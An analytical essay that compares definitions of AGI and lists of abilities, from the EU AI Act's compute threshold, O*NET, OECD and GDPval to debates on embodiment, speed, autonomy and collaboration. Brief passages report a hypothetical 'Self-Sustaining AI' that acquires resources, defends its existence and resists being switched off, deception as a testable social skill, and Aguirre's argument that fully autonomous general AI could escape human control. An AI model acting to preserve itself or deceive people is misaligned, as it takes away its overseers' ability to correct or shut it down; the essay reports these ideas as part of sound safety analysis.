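Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model probably counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computing power was used to train it. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about three times the threshold number of operations, so the law classes many systems as "general" that few people would call AGI.

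Training compute would be a poor way to define general intelligence, because it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But it suits a regulator better than a list of abilities would, because a company can calculate it before the model is finished, while a full set of ability tests would take longer and leave more to argue about.

### Lists built from jobs

O*NET, a US government database that describes about 900 occupations, lists 52 abilities in four groups: 21 cognitive, 10 psychomotor (such as finger dexterity), 9 physical (such as stamina) and 12 sensory (such as night vision). More than half concern the body or the senses, because many jobs depend on them. Only one, memorization, covers memory, while the ten-domain definition has three domains for it. O*NET puts social abilities such as negotiation in a separate list of skills, so researchers who use only the list of abilities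 will miss them.

Economists use O*NET to estimate how exposed each job is to AI. In 2021 Edward Felten and colleagues asked people recruited online how closely ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. They then calculated an exposure score for each occupation from the abilities it requires. The score measures how relevant AI is to a job, not whether AI can do it.

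Researchers working mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, put a shorter list between AI tests and jobs. Tolan and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, linked 328 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and the abilities to 59 kinds of work task. They took the abilities from research on people, animals and machines:

- memory, attention and search, and planning
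- visual processing, auditory processing, sensorimotor interaction and navigation
- comprehension and expression, communication, and mind modeling and social interaction
- conceptualization and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning
- emotion and self-control, and metacognition

The study measured how much research activity there was on each benchmark, not how well AI performed on it. A high score for vision meant many people were working on it. That may predict future progress, but it can't show that a system has reached human level.

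Relying on O*NET has two other drawbacks. O*NET describes American jobs, and the same occupation can involve different work in a poorer country. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) therefore combines the scores of Felten and colleagues with surveys of workers in 53 countries. Studies based on O*NET also tend to treat everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) instead uses British surveys in which workers rated how important various tasks were in their own jobs.

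In May 2026, the OECD published a measure that links its nine scales to O*NET's occupations. It compares the level a job requires with the level AI has reached. For example, according to the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, a teacher adapting lessons to students with different needs requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. On the 2024 ratings, AI was two levels short in language, three in social interaction and two in problem solving.

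InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) gives the total gap for several groups of occupations. Office and administrative work has the smallest gap, at 0.8, followed by production at 2.0 and food preparation and serving at 2.5. Legal work and education both have a gap of 5.8, and community and social service has the largest, at 6.4.

Oddly, waiters and cooks come out closer to AI than lawyers do. This is probably because their work requires only modest levels on most of the scales, so the gaps add up to a small total. But a total of gaps, like an average of scores, can hide a crucial failure. A robot that can't carry plates through a crowded restaurant can't do a waiter's job, even if it meets all the other requirements.

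The choice of method can reverse the ranking of jobs. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, finds that exposure measures vary widely. Recent measures based on AI's capabilities tend to give high scores to analytical and managerial jobs, yet InvestmentNews reports that chief executives and lawyers are among the least exposed on the OECD's measure. Both results could be right, because AI can be relevant to much of a lawyer's work without reaching the level that the whole job requires.

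### OpenAI's charter and GDPval

OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It lists no domains, and its combining rule is the word "most". The charter doesn't specify whether to count occupations, hours or wages. A system with no body might qualify by doing well-paid desk jobs if the measure is wages, but would probably need to handle more physical work if the measure is the number of workers. Neither measure includes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

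GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, makes part of this definition concrete. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From each sector it chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer, for a total of 44.

| Sector | Examples of the occupations |
|---|---|
| Real estate | Property managers, concierges |
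| Government | Social workers, compliance officers |
| Manufacturing | Mechanical engineers, purchasing agents |
| Professional and technical services | Software developers, lawyers |
| Health care and social assistance | Registered nurses, medical secretaries |
| Finance and insurance | Financial analysts, customer service representatives |
| Retail | Pharmacists, private detectives |
| Wholesale | Sales managers, order clerks |
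| Information | Reporters, film and video editors |

People with long experience in these occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as producing legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Other experts then compared the AI's result with a human professional's, without knowing which was which.

The selection rule excludes farming, construction and transport entirely, and covers only the part of nursing that can be done on a computer. The test also gives the system a well-defined assignment, whereas a real employee often has to work out what the assignment is. An AI that beat the professionals on every task would show that it could produce much of the written and digital output of 44 occupations. The charter's definition requires more, including a high degree of autonomy.

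GDPval still directly tests whether an AI can use several abilities together, which lists of abilities don't. A good legal brief, for example, requires knowledge, reasoning, planning and writing.

### Where the lists agree

The table compares eight lists of abilities. "Own" means the domain has its own main entry or, in O*NET, one of the 52 entries. "Part" means it appears inside a broader entry or task. Some placements are judgment calls because the lists divide abilities differently. The table omits the AI Act, the charter and GDPval because they don't list abilities.

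| Domain | Ten-domain definition | Google DeepMind | Newell test | Decathlon | Adams and colleagues | OECD | O*NET | Tolan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or knowledge | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Language | Own | Part | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Reasoning or problem solving | Own | Own | Part | Part | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Learning | Part | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own | – | Own |
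| Vision | Own | Part | – | Own | Part | Own | Own | Own |
| Movement | Part | Part | – | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Hearing | Own | Part | – | – | Part | Part | Own | Own |
| Mathematics | Own | Part | – | – | Own | Part | Own | Own |
| Social ability | Part | Own | – | Part | Own | Own | – | Own |
| Planning | Part | Part | – | Part | Own | Part | – | Own |
| Metacognition or self-awareness | – | Own | Own | – | Part | Own | – | Own |
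| Attention | – | Own | – | – | Own | – | Own | Own |
| Creativity | Part | Part | – | – | Own | Own | Own | – |
| Speed | Own | – | Own | Part | – | Part | Own | – |
| Emotion | – | Part | – | – | Own | Part | – | Own |
| Motivation | – | – | – | – | Own | – | – | – |

All eight lists include memory or knowledge, language and reasoning in some form. Only O*NET's abilities omit learning, and only the Newell test omits vision and movement. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists' writers had read much of the same psychology. The lists also use the same words for very different requirements. For example, a system shows memory in the decathlon by recognizing things it has encountered before, while in the ten-domain definition it may have to apply a user's instruction after a week's worth of other experiences.

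Planning and emotion each have their own entry on only two lists, those of Adams and colleagues and Tolan and colleagues, though four other lists include planning in a broader entry. Motivation appears on only one list, as do a few entries too unusual to include in the table, such as physical strength in O*NET and having evolved in the Newell test.

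## Must a generally intelligent system see, hear, move and be quick?

Writers of these lists agree about reasoning and memory but not about physical and sensory abilities. O*NET's list is mostly about movement, strength and the senses, while the ten-domain definition leaves out nearly all physical skills but assigns 30% of the score to sight, hearing and speed. These choices determine whether a system that only reads and writes could count as generally intelligent.

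### The case for leaving out the body

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the equipment it works through. For example, a surgeon who loses the use of both hands can no longer operate but is as intelligent as before.

Google DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), similarly holds that physical skill makes a system more general but that AGI doesn't require it. The paper does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

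Morris and colleagues give little argument for treating the body differently. They observe that most definitions of AGI cover only non-physical tasks, and that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call the exclusion unexplained and odd, because physical tasks are no harder to test. Their example is Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposed test, in which a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. They argue that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgment that can influence which systems companies build.

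That criticism of the 2023 paper is fair. If robots lag behind, AGI will arrive later under a definition that includes the body, but this doesn't make the definition wrong. The reason Hendrycks and colleagues give is better because it is a principle we can check against people who lack some of these abilities.

### Paralyzed, blind and deaf people

The principle works well for movement. Someone paralyzed from the neck down can still reason, remember, learn and plan. On the ten-domain test, this person would lose only a few points, such as the one for moving a mouse quickly.

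It works less well for sight and hearing, since eyes and ears are sensors too. A blind adult would lose ten points for visual processing, four for visual working memory, two for working memory tasks that combine images with sound or text, and two for matrix puzzles shown as pictures. That leaves a maximum of 82, or less if any speed or recall tests use images. A deaf adult could lose up to 14 points. Since only a score of 100 counts as AGI, neither could meet the standard.

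Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their visual domain measures more than eyesight, since it includes skills such as mental rotation, which a blind person can do with a shape felt by hand. But the test shows the shapes as pictures, so someone who can't see gets no credit for having the skill. An examiner who wanted to measure only the mind would have to present each problem through a sense that the test-taker has.

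The comparison with disabled people also has a limit. Blind people still learn about the world through hearing, touch and movement, and paralyzed people can usually see and hear, but a text-only model has none of these abilities. The examples show that general intelligence is possible when a particular sense is missing, but not that it is possible when all of them are.

### The case for counting the body

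If a definition is meant to follow human psychology, leaving out part of what psychologists found needs a reason. CHC theory includes touch, smell, the sense of body position and motor skill, but Carroll had doubts about most of them, so their inclusion is weak support for counting them as intelligence.

Two papers give more weight to the full human range. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) ranks models of analogy and metaphor by how closely they resemble human cognition. The criteria are whether a model's internal workings match psychological theories of how people think, how many kinds of ability it covers, and how well its accuracy, errors and timing match people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained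 on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments. The papers share two authors, so they aren't independent support for the scheme.

Da Pelo and colleagues base half of a system's generality score on four cognitive domains and half on sensory and motor abilities, so a system that gets zero for the second half can score at most 0.5. Centaur gets full marks for quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning and language, but zero for vision because it handles only text, which makes its cognitive average 0.75. It also gets zero for sensory and motor abilities, which lowers its generality score to 0.375.

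The paper justifies this weighting by citing evidence that the body is central to human cognition, but that evidence doesn't determine the exact weight. If the sensory and motor category were one of five equal domains, Centaur would score 0.6. The category also includes visual processing, which already has its own domain, so a system that can't see loses credit twice.

The weighting makes more sense for judging whether a model can help explain how people think, which is the paper's purpose, than for defining AGI. A model with no senses or movement leaves out much of what there is to explain. But under this scheme, a paralyzed person with an excellent mind would presumably get half marks for the sensory and motor category and a total of 0.75. That score is a reasonable description of the range of things the person can do, but a poor measure of intelligence.

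### The argument from embodied cognition

Some researchers think a body is necessary for a different reason, which is that general intelligence can't develop without one. Kremelberg (2019), in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, reviews findings from neuroscience and concludes that people need a body to develop advanced cognition, including language. Kremelberg infers that AGI will need one too.

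The 2025 survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* calls embodiment "the foundation of general intelligence". It says that an embodied system necessarily has agency, meaning that it acts on its own goals and needs and controls what it does. It also says that a system with rich senses and unlimited opportunities to explore will gain extensive intellectual abilities and connect objective experience with values and cultural expectations. Conventional methods, according to the survey, produce systems that are "inherently rigid and mechanistic".

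Parts of Kremelberg's argument are too strong. A factory robot that repeats one weld all day has a body but no goals of its own, and software agents now pursue long tasks without a body. The inference also depends on machines developing as children do, but language models learn from far more text than any child could read.

A definition need not list bodily abilities even if the argument is right. Suppose a system could learn common sense only by handling objects. Without a body, it would do badly on tests of common sense, so tests in the existing domains would already reveal the problem. Morris and colleagues accept that some world knowledge may require physical experience, and that a body may therefore be critical to some ways of building AGI. This is consistent with leaving physical tasks out of the definition, because whether a system has an ability is a separate question from how it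 acquired it.

### Positions in between

In Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues place motor control under the generation faculty, alongside writing, speaking and operating a computer. They don't specify how much motor control should count, so a system with no limbs might still get a good generation score from its other outputs.

Burnell and colleagues treat the senses in a similar way. Sight and hearing have detailed entries under perception, while touch, smell and the perception of temperature get only a brief mention. They think these other senses could help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing, but say their importance for intelligent behavior is unclear. In a footnote, they add that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each one would probably help. This is more lenient toward a blind system than the 2025 definition.

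Burnell and colleagues also count taking in text directly, which people can't do, as a kind of perception. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are short chunks converted into numbers. The conversion loses some information, which is one reason models have had trouble with spelling, but it also spares the model from having to find the letters on a page. Including text input is practical because most current systems depend on it, though the list then covers a machine's way of reading in more detail than the human sense of touch.

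Other researchers define a separate goal for machines with bodies. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines embodied AGI as a system that interacts as people do and performs varied, open-ended tasks in the real world at a human level. It sets out five levels, modeled on those for self-driving cars, and places the robots of early 2025 between the first and second. *Physical AI* (2026) requires "Physical AGI" to work across different tasks, surroundings and bodies, and to learn skills it lacks without being redesigned for each task.

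Separate names for AGI with and without a body solve much of the problem. A company could say that its system had reached AGI but not embodied AGI, and readers would know what was missing. The forum post *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* says that whether AGI needs a body depends on the definition. The post defines AGI as a system at least as good as a human "in every aspect", which includes physical tasks such as making coffee.

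### Is language enough?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes furthest in the other direction. He argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models. In Musser's account of the argument, predicting the next word is an unusual narrow task because a model has to learn both grammar and a great deal about the world to do it well. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Such a system can also use language to call on other software where it is weak.

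In a 2021 article, he had considered what the successful teaching of deaf-blind children implies about learning through language, as Philosophy Now's *Whats Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* recounts. These children show how much a person can learn without sight or hearing. But their teachers usually use touch, for example by spelling words into the children's hands while they handle the objects, so the children don't learn from language alone.

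Evidence from brain damage also suggests that human intelligence is more than language. Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words can still do math, play chess and compose music. If reasoning were part of language, they would lose it too. A language test therefore can't replace tests of reasoning in people.

Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated. He may be right, since we can't infer from evidence about adult brains what a network can learn from text. But other abilities are separate in these models. In 2025, for example, the best models beat most people at matrix puzzles presented in words but not at those presented in pictures. Morris and colleagues also object to a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. They agree that generality is crucial, but say a model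 that can attempt math or code without being reliably correct isn't general enough.

Language models can control robots better than this evidence might suggest. In November 2026, they held the top two places in the company Playground's ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. These models also process camera images, though, so their results don't show that text alone would be enough to control a robot.

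### What the robot results would change

Until recently, nearly every language model would have scored zero on movement if the list had included it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practices a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A definition that included movement could use a test like this to score models that have no body of their own.

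Models built for robots already do well at some narrow jobs. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial of Google DeepMind's latest robot model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

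Results on other tasks varied more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, up from 0% for the earlier model, and took a hanging mug down and put it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29%. It swept debris into a dustpan in only 52% of attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the pace of improvement and credits the recent speed-up to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In August 2026 the best system could complete a quarter of the tasks on five benchmarks at least four times out of five. By November the figure was 43%, after growing by only eight points over the whole previous year. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

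How much this would affect a verdict depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose we restored the four abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped and weighted all 14 equally. A system with full marks on the original ten domains and zero on the other four would fall from 100% to 71%, and GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 41%. If the lowest score decided the result, the first system would fall to zero. A model like Astra would get some credit for movement, but controlling a simulated robot doesn't test smell and barely tests touch.

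The robot tests also make it harder to separate the mind from the body it controls. In RoboColiseum, a simulated competition that 新智元 describes in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models beat specialized robot systems at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialized system at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The robot's hands had not changed, so the model had lacked knowledge of how to use them.

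A person who has been paralyzed for years could have given the robot that advice. Knowing how to lift a pot is therefore a mental ability, even though lifting it takes a body, so a definition that leaves out physical abilities can still include a test of it. The 2025 definition already includes this kind of knowledge to a small extent. In one of its visual reasoning tasks, the system must say which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase.

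Including the body fully would raise harder questions about what to test. In RoboColiseum, removing the record of a model's earlier actions cut its success at putting blocks in a box from all four layouts to two, because it kept repeating a failed movement. The score therefore depends on the combination of model, robot and harness. A fair human baseline would also need to separate control from strength and dexterity, perhaps by having people steer the same robot using the same camera images.

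### Is speed an ability or a measure of performance?

A success rate alone can mislead because it leaves out how long the task took. For the same competition, 新智元 reports an average time of 32.5 minutes in one set of instruction-following tests, and 58 minutes when the model got no feedback about errors in its movements. Few people would call a robot human-level if it took half an hour to do a simple household chore, even if it succeeded.

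Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a full domain, worth 10% of the total. The seven tests GPT-5 failed include reaction time, comparing two stimuli and moving a pointer. Several require seeing or hearing, which GPT-5 did slowly, so the speed domain partly measures the senses again.

All ten tests use simple tasks, so the speed domain also doesn't measure slowness on hard ones. GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, but this didn't lower its mathematics score. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed within every faculty instead of treating it as a separate faculty. In their example, a system that can fix a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. A profile with a time for each faculty would show this difference, which a separate speed domain wouldn't capture.

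Burnell and colleagues point out that a good strategy or relevant knowledge can make a system faster, but so can better hardware. A company that runs the same model on faster chips can gain points for speed without improving how the model thinks. Reynolds also objects to the weight given to speed, since a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories gets the same credit as one that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed, although being unable to store memories is a much more serious failure.

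Da Pelo and colleagues also keep speed off their list of domains, but they reward systems for taking about as long as people do, not for being fast. Their timing score is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the gap between the system's time and the human time, divided by the human time. A system that takes as long as people do scores 1, and one that takes ten times as long scores 0.1. One that finishes in a tenth of the time scores about 0.53, so it loses almost half the credit for being faster. This makes sense for modeling human thought but not for defining AGI, because a system that is as accurate as a person and faster has at least matched the person.

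Measuring speed in every faculty is the better choice for AGI, as long as the definition includes time limits. Without them, a system could pass even if it took a year to give each answer. The limits should depend on the task, since an interpreter has to keep up with a speaker, while a mathematician can spend a month on a proof.

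## Are autonomy, social ability and collaboration domains of intelligence?

A system could pass almost every test in the ten-domain definition by answering one prompt and waiting for the next. It would never have to choose what to work on, keep a project going for a month or collaborate with anyone. Some writers consider these part of general intelligence, while others treat them as facts about how people use a system.

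### Three meanings of autonomy

Writers use "autonomy" for the ability to set and pursue goals over long periods, for permission to act without supervision, and for having goals of one's own. People often have some of these without the others. A junior doctor may be able to run a ward for a week but still need a senior doctor's signature. If the hospital drops that requirement, the doctor gains permission but no new ability. An accountant can pursue clients' goals skillfully for decades without sharing them, and a toddler has many goals but can't plan a week.

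Early definitions of AGI included autonomy without separating the ability to work unaided from permission to do so. Burnell and colleagues quote the 2007 book by Goertzel and Pennachin, which required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and that sounds like an ability. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which could refer to either the ability or the permission.

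Hendrycks and colleagues don't include autonomy as a domain. The closest ability on their list is planning, which is worth one point out of 100. In their example, a system has to schedule a 14-day trip to three European cities, given the length of each stay, the available direct flights and the dates when a friend can meet in one of the cities. The system has to produce a plan, but it doesn't have to carry it out or change it if a flight is canceled.

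The same paper uses a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Such a system could arrive before or after AGI, and it might be very hard to switch off even if it were bad at mathematics.

Google DeepMind's list, by Burnell and colleagues, includes goal setting, planning and resolving contradictory goals among the executive functions. They don't specify whether a system must come up with its goals without instructions, and their list has no entry for permission.

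### Autonomy as a choice about how to use AI

Morris and colleagues put permission on a scale of its own, separate from their levels of AGI. The examples below date from 2023.

| Level | Who does what | Example | One risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None added by AI |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | People lose skills |
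| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarizing documents | People trust it too much |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | People form one-sided attachments to AI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing research on protein folding | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant, not yet possible at the time | AI pursues the wrong goals |

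Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. Morris and colleagues compare this to driving. Even after cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners and driving examiners will need cars that can't. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone.

They also want definitions of AGI to depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it, because laws and safety concerns can delay deployment. This is a strong reason to leave permission out of a list of domains. If a company let its model send emails without approval, the model would gain autonomy in this sense without getting better at anything.

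*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives an example in which an agent's model, tools, surroundings and assigned task stay the same while the user's role changes. The user can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the long-term planning and approves each action, while an observer can read the agent's activity logs but can't intervene. The user can also be another agent.

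Other scales are harder to interpret because they combine ability with permission. Lassiter and Bent describe one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in which a system at the middle level does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. The person might make those decisions because the system can't or because its owner doesn't want it to. Level 5 of the DeepMind scale has a similar problem because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI acts as people want and knows when to consult them. A reckless system that nobody supervises wouldn't fit anywhere on the scale.

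### Lists that give autonomy its own entry

Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, name goal-directed autonomy as one of five components of cognition. They divide it into forming goals, planning and adapting, and sticking with a goal. They list it because a system working alone for a long time has to keep its objectives coherent as conditions change, and doing well on short tasks doesn't show that it can.

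Their best evidence for a separate entry is goal drift, in which an agent moves away from its objective as its interactions accumulate. An agent could write an excellent plan and still drift, so a planning test would miss the problem. But they found their five components by looking for recurring weaknesses in published AI research. This is a sensible way to decide what to work on next, but it leaves out what AI already does well, so it can't produce a complete list of what general intelligence requires.

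Akinrele and colleagues also object that AI systems lack the "intrinsic drives", or goals of their own, needed to explore and learn without instructions. The 2009 workshop list by Adams and colleagues comes closest to including such drives, since motivation is one of its 14 areas.

Lassiter and Bent list autonomy separately from goal-directed behavior, but they are describing what makes a system an agent, not what makes it intelligent. Under goal-directed behavior they include a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates a system's "volition" from 0 to 4. A system at 0 acts only when prompted, one at 3 starts multi-step plans on its own, and one at 4 keeps directing its own activity across different situations. Chiappetta and Mahari based the test on philosophy and American court decisions about intent. They mean the ratings to help people manage risk, so a high rating is a reason for caution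 rather than an achievement like a high score for memory or reasoning.

| | Pursuing goals over time | Permission to act alone | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Partly, under reasoning | Left out | Left out |
| Burnell and colleagues | Under executive functions | Left out | Unclear |
| Morris and colleagues | Not listed separately | On a separate scale | Left out |
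| Akinrele and colleagues | Its own component | Partly, in the same component | In the same component |
| Lassiter and Bent | Under goal-directed behavior | Under autonomy | Partly, as volition |

Only the ability to pursue goals over time clearly belongs in a definition of general intelligence. Testers can measure it by giving people and AI systems the same long project and changing the conditions partway through. A single point for planning seems far too little weight for this ability, though the points for long-term memory cover part of what such a project requires.

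Having goals of one's own is a weaker candidate for a domain of intelligence, since an assistant who adopts an employer's goals is no less intelligent. The best argument for including it is that people notice problems nobody assigned to them, but a test can cover that by giving a broad instruction. For example, testers could ask a system to keep a small library running well and see whether it notices a leaking roof.

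### Social ability: one domain or several?

Hendrycks and colleagues spread social ability across their domains. They count understanding how other people feel as common sense, recognizing emotions in faces as part of describing images, and theory of mind as reasoning. Social content appears even in memory retrieval, where one task is to list ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, and in speed, where one task is to pick the angriest voice as fast as possible.

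A system could get full marks on all of these without negotiating, keeping a promise or settling an argument. The total also can't show that a system is socially inept, because the lost points would be spread across several domains.

Burnell and colleagues instead make social cognition one of their ten faculties. It includes reading social cues, theory of mind, and the social skills of cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Cooperation means working with others toward a shared goal, while negotiation applies when goals conflict. Burnell and colleagues expect a system weak in this faculty to do badly in complex dealings with people. The job-focused lists from the OECD and from Tolan and colleagues also include social interaction as a separate entry, which makes sense because much work involves other people.

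Including deception is awkward. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could be harmful in some contexts. Morris and colleagues lean toward testing dangerous abilities, because most also have good uses, and suggest doing so in a sealed-off environment. They warn that a public test could help malicious people train systems to deceive.

A low score on a deception test can also reflect unwillingness rather than inability. A model trained never to lie might score zero even if it could fool almost anyone. Testers could reduce this problem by using games such as poker, in which everyone has agreed to bluffing.

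Treating social ability as a separate faculty is better for a profile, because readers can see a social weakness at once. Separating it matters less for a definition that requires full marks in every domain, as long as the tests include dealing with other people, but the tests in the 2025 definition mostly don't.

### Collaboration and the problem of the partner

Collaboration seems to be a combination of other abilities. Two people assembling a wardrobe each have to work out what the other knows, explain themselves, remember who agreed to do what, and change the plan when a panel is upside down. Someone who can do all of this should be a good collaborator, so a separate domain for collaboration might add nothing.

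Two studies from 2025 suggest that solo tests do not fully measure how well a model works with people. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two language models, and collected 7,336 conversations. A model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

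Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used a statistical model on results from 667 people to separate skill at solving problems alone from skill at solving them with AI, and found that the two were distinct. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with AI, but not when they worked alone. This is good evidence that collaboration is more than solo problem solving, though it may still be a product of problem solving and theory of mind. The study measured the people's ability to collaborate, not the models', and answering exam questions with a chatbot is a narrow kind of teamwork.

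The result of any collaboration test also depends on the partner. Suppose System A solves 80% of a set of problems with an expert and 50% with a beginner, while System B solves 70% with the expert and 65% with the beginner. System A then scores 10 points higher than System B if the testers recruit experts, but 15 points lower if they recruit beginners. To judge how much a system helps, the testers also need to know how many problems each partner can solve alone.

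Human partners can also cause failures that look like the system's fault. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some didn't realize when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to send a prompt because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

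Testers can deal with much of this by assigning partners at random, using the same mix of partners for every system, and reporting results for each kind of partner. Replacing the system with a human stranger in some pairs would also provide a human baseline. Simulated partners are cheaper and more consistent, but a system might learn to work with the simulation and still be bad with people.

Scales of collaboration don't solve the problem because they don't measure how well a system collaborates. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) describes three "collaboration levels", in which AI is a tool, a partner or an autonomous agent. At the highest level, people provide little more than goals and limits. The scale measures how much people hand over to AI, so a system can be at the top of it and still collaborate badly.

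### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, OpenAI told its employees about five stages for tracking its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes an internal document that Bloomberg had reproduced, and PYMNTS, a business news site, adds details.

| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2. Reasoners | Solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
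| 3. Agents | Act for a user for several days |
| 4. Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5. Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

At the time, OpenAI put itself at stage 1 and thought it was close to stage 2.

The stages are roughly in order of autonomy. A chatbot needs a person for every exchange, an agent can go for days without one, and an AI that does the work of an organization might need people only to set its overall direction. Collaboration becomes relevant at the last stage, because organizations normally divide their work among many people. But one very capable system could meet the description without working with other AI agents.

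The order of the stages is partly arbitrary. Stages 2 and 4 describe how difficult the thinking is, not how independently the system does it. A narrow program, such as one for protein folding, can also help with invention without being able to hold a conversation, so it would reach stage 4 without passing stage 1. Stage 4 is itself ambiguous about autonomy. The document describes AI that can "aid in invention", while PYMNTS describes AI that develops innovations, which could mean doing so alone.

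Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale. None of the stages is called AGI. Stage 5 seems too high for human-level AI, because no single person can do the work of a large organization, but stage 3 doesn't require an agent to be good at most kinds of work. The stages are useful for describing what a company plans to build next, but they can't replace a list of domains because they omit vision, memory and most of the other abilities on such lists.

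### Aguirre's case for keeping autonomy separate

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). "Full" AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. Aguirre acknowledges that no individual person meets this threshold.

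Aguirre separates the three properties because he thinks the greatest danger comes from combining them. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, gives examples of systems with only one. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow and not very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor especially capable. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is extremely capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. A system with all three could replace people entirely, and he argues that people could not control it because they could not understand or predict it.

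Aguirre therefore wants companies to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or has strict limits on it, and he wants developers of systems that combine all three to be strictly liable for any harm. A single intelligence score that included autonomy would be of little use for such a law, because a brilliant adviser that took no actions could get the same score as a less brilliant agent that nobody supervised.

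Aguirre weakens his argument by using "autonomy" for both permission and ability. He defines it as independence of action, but when he writes that autonomy lags in current systems, he includes "long-range flexible planning". A company can withhold permission from a system, but it can't easily remove the ability to plan from one that is highly intelligent and general, because most lists of domains count planning as part of intelligence. The safety of a highly capable tool may therefore depend on how well its limits work, which is why Aguirre wants guarantees with a calculated probability of failure.

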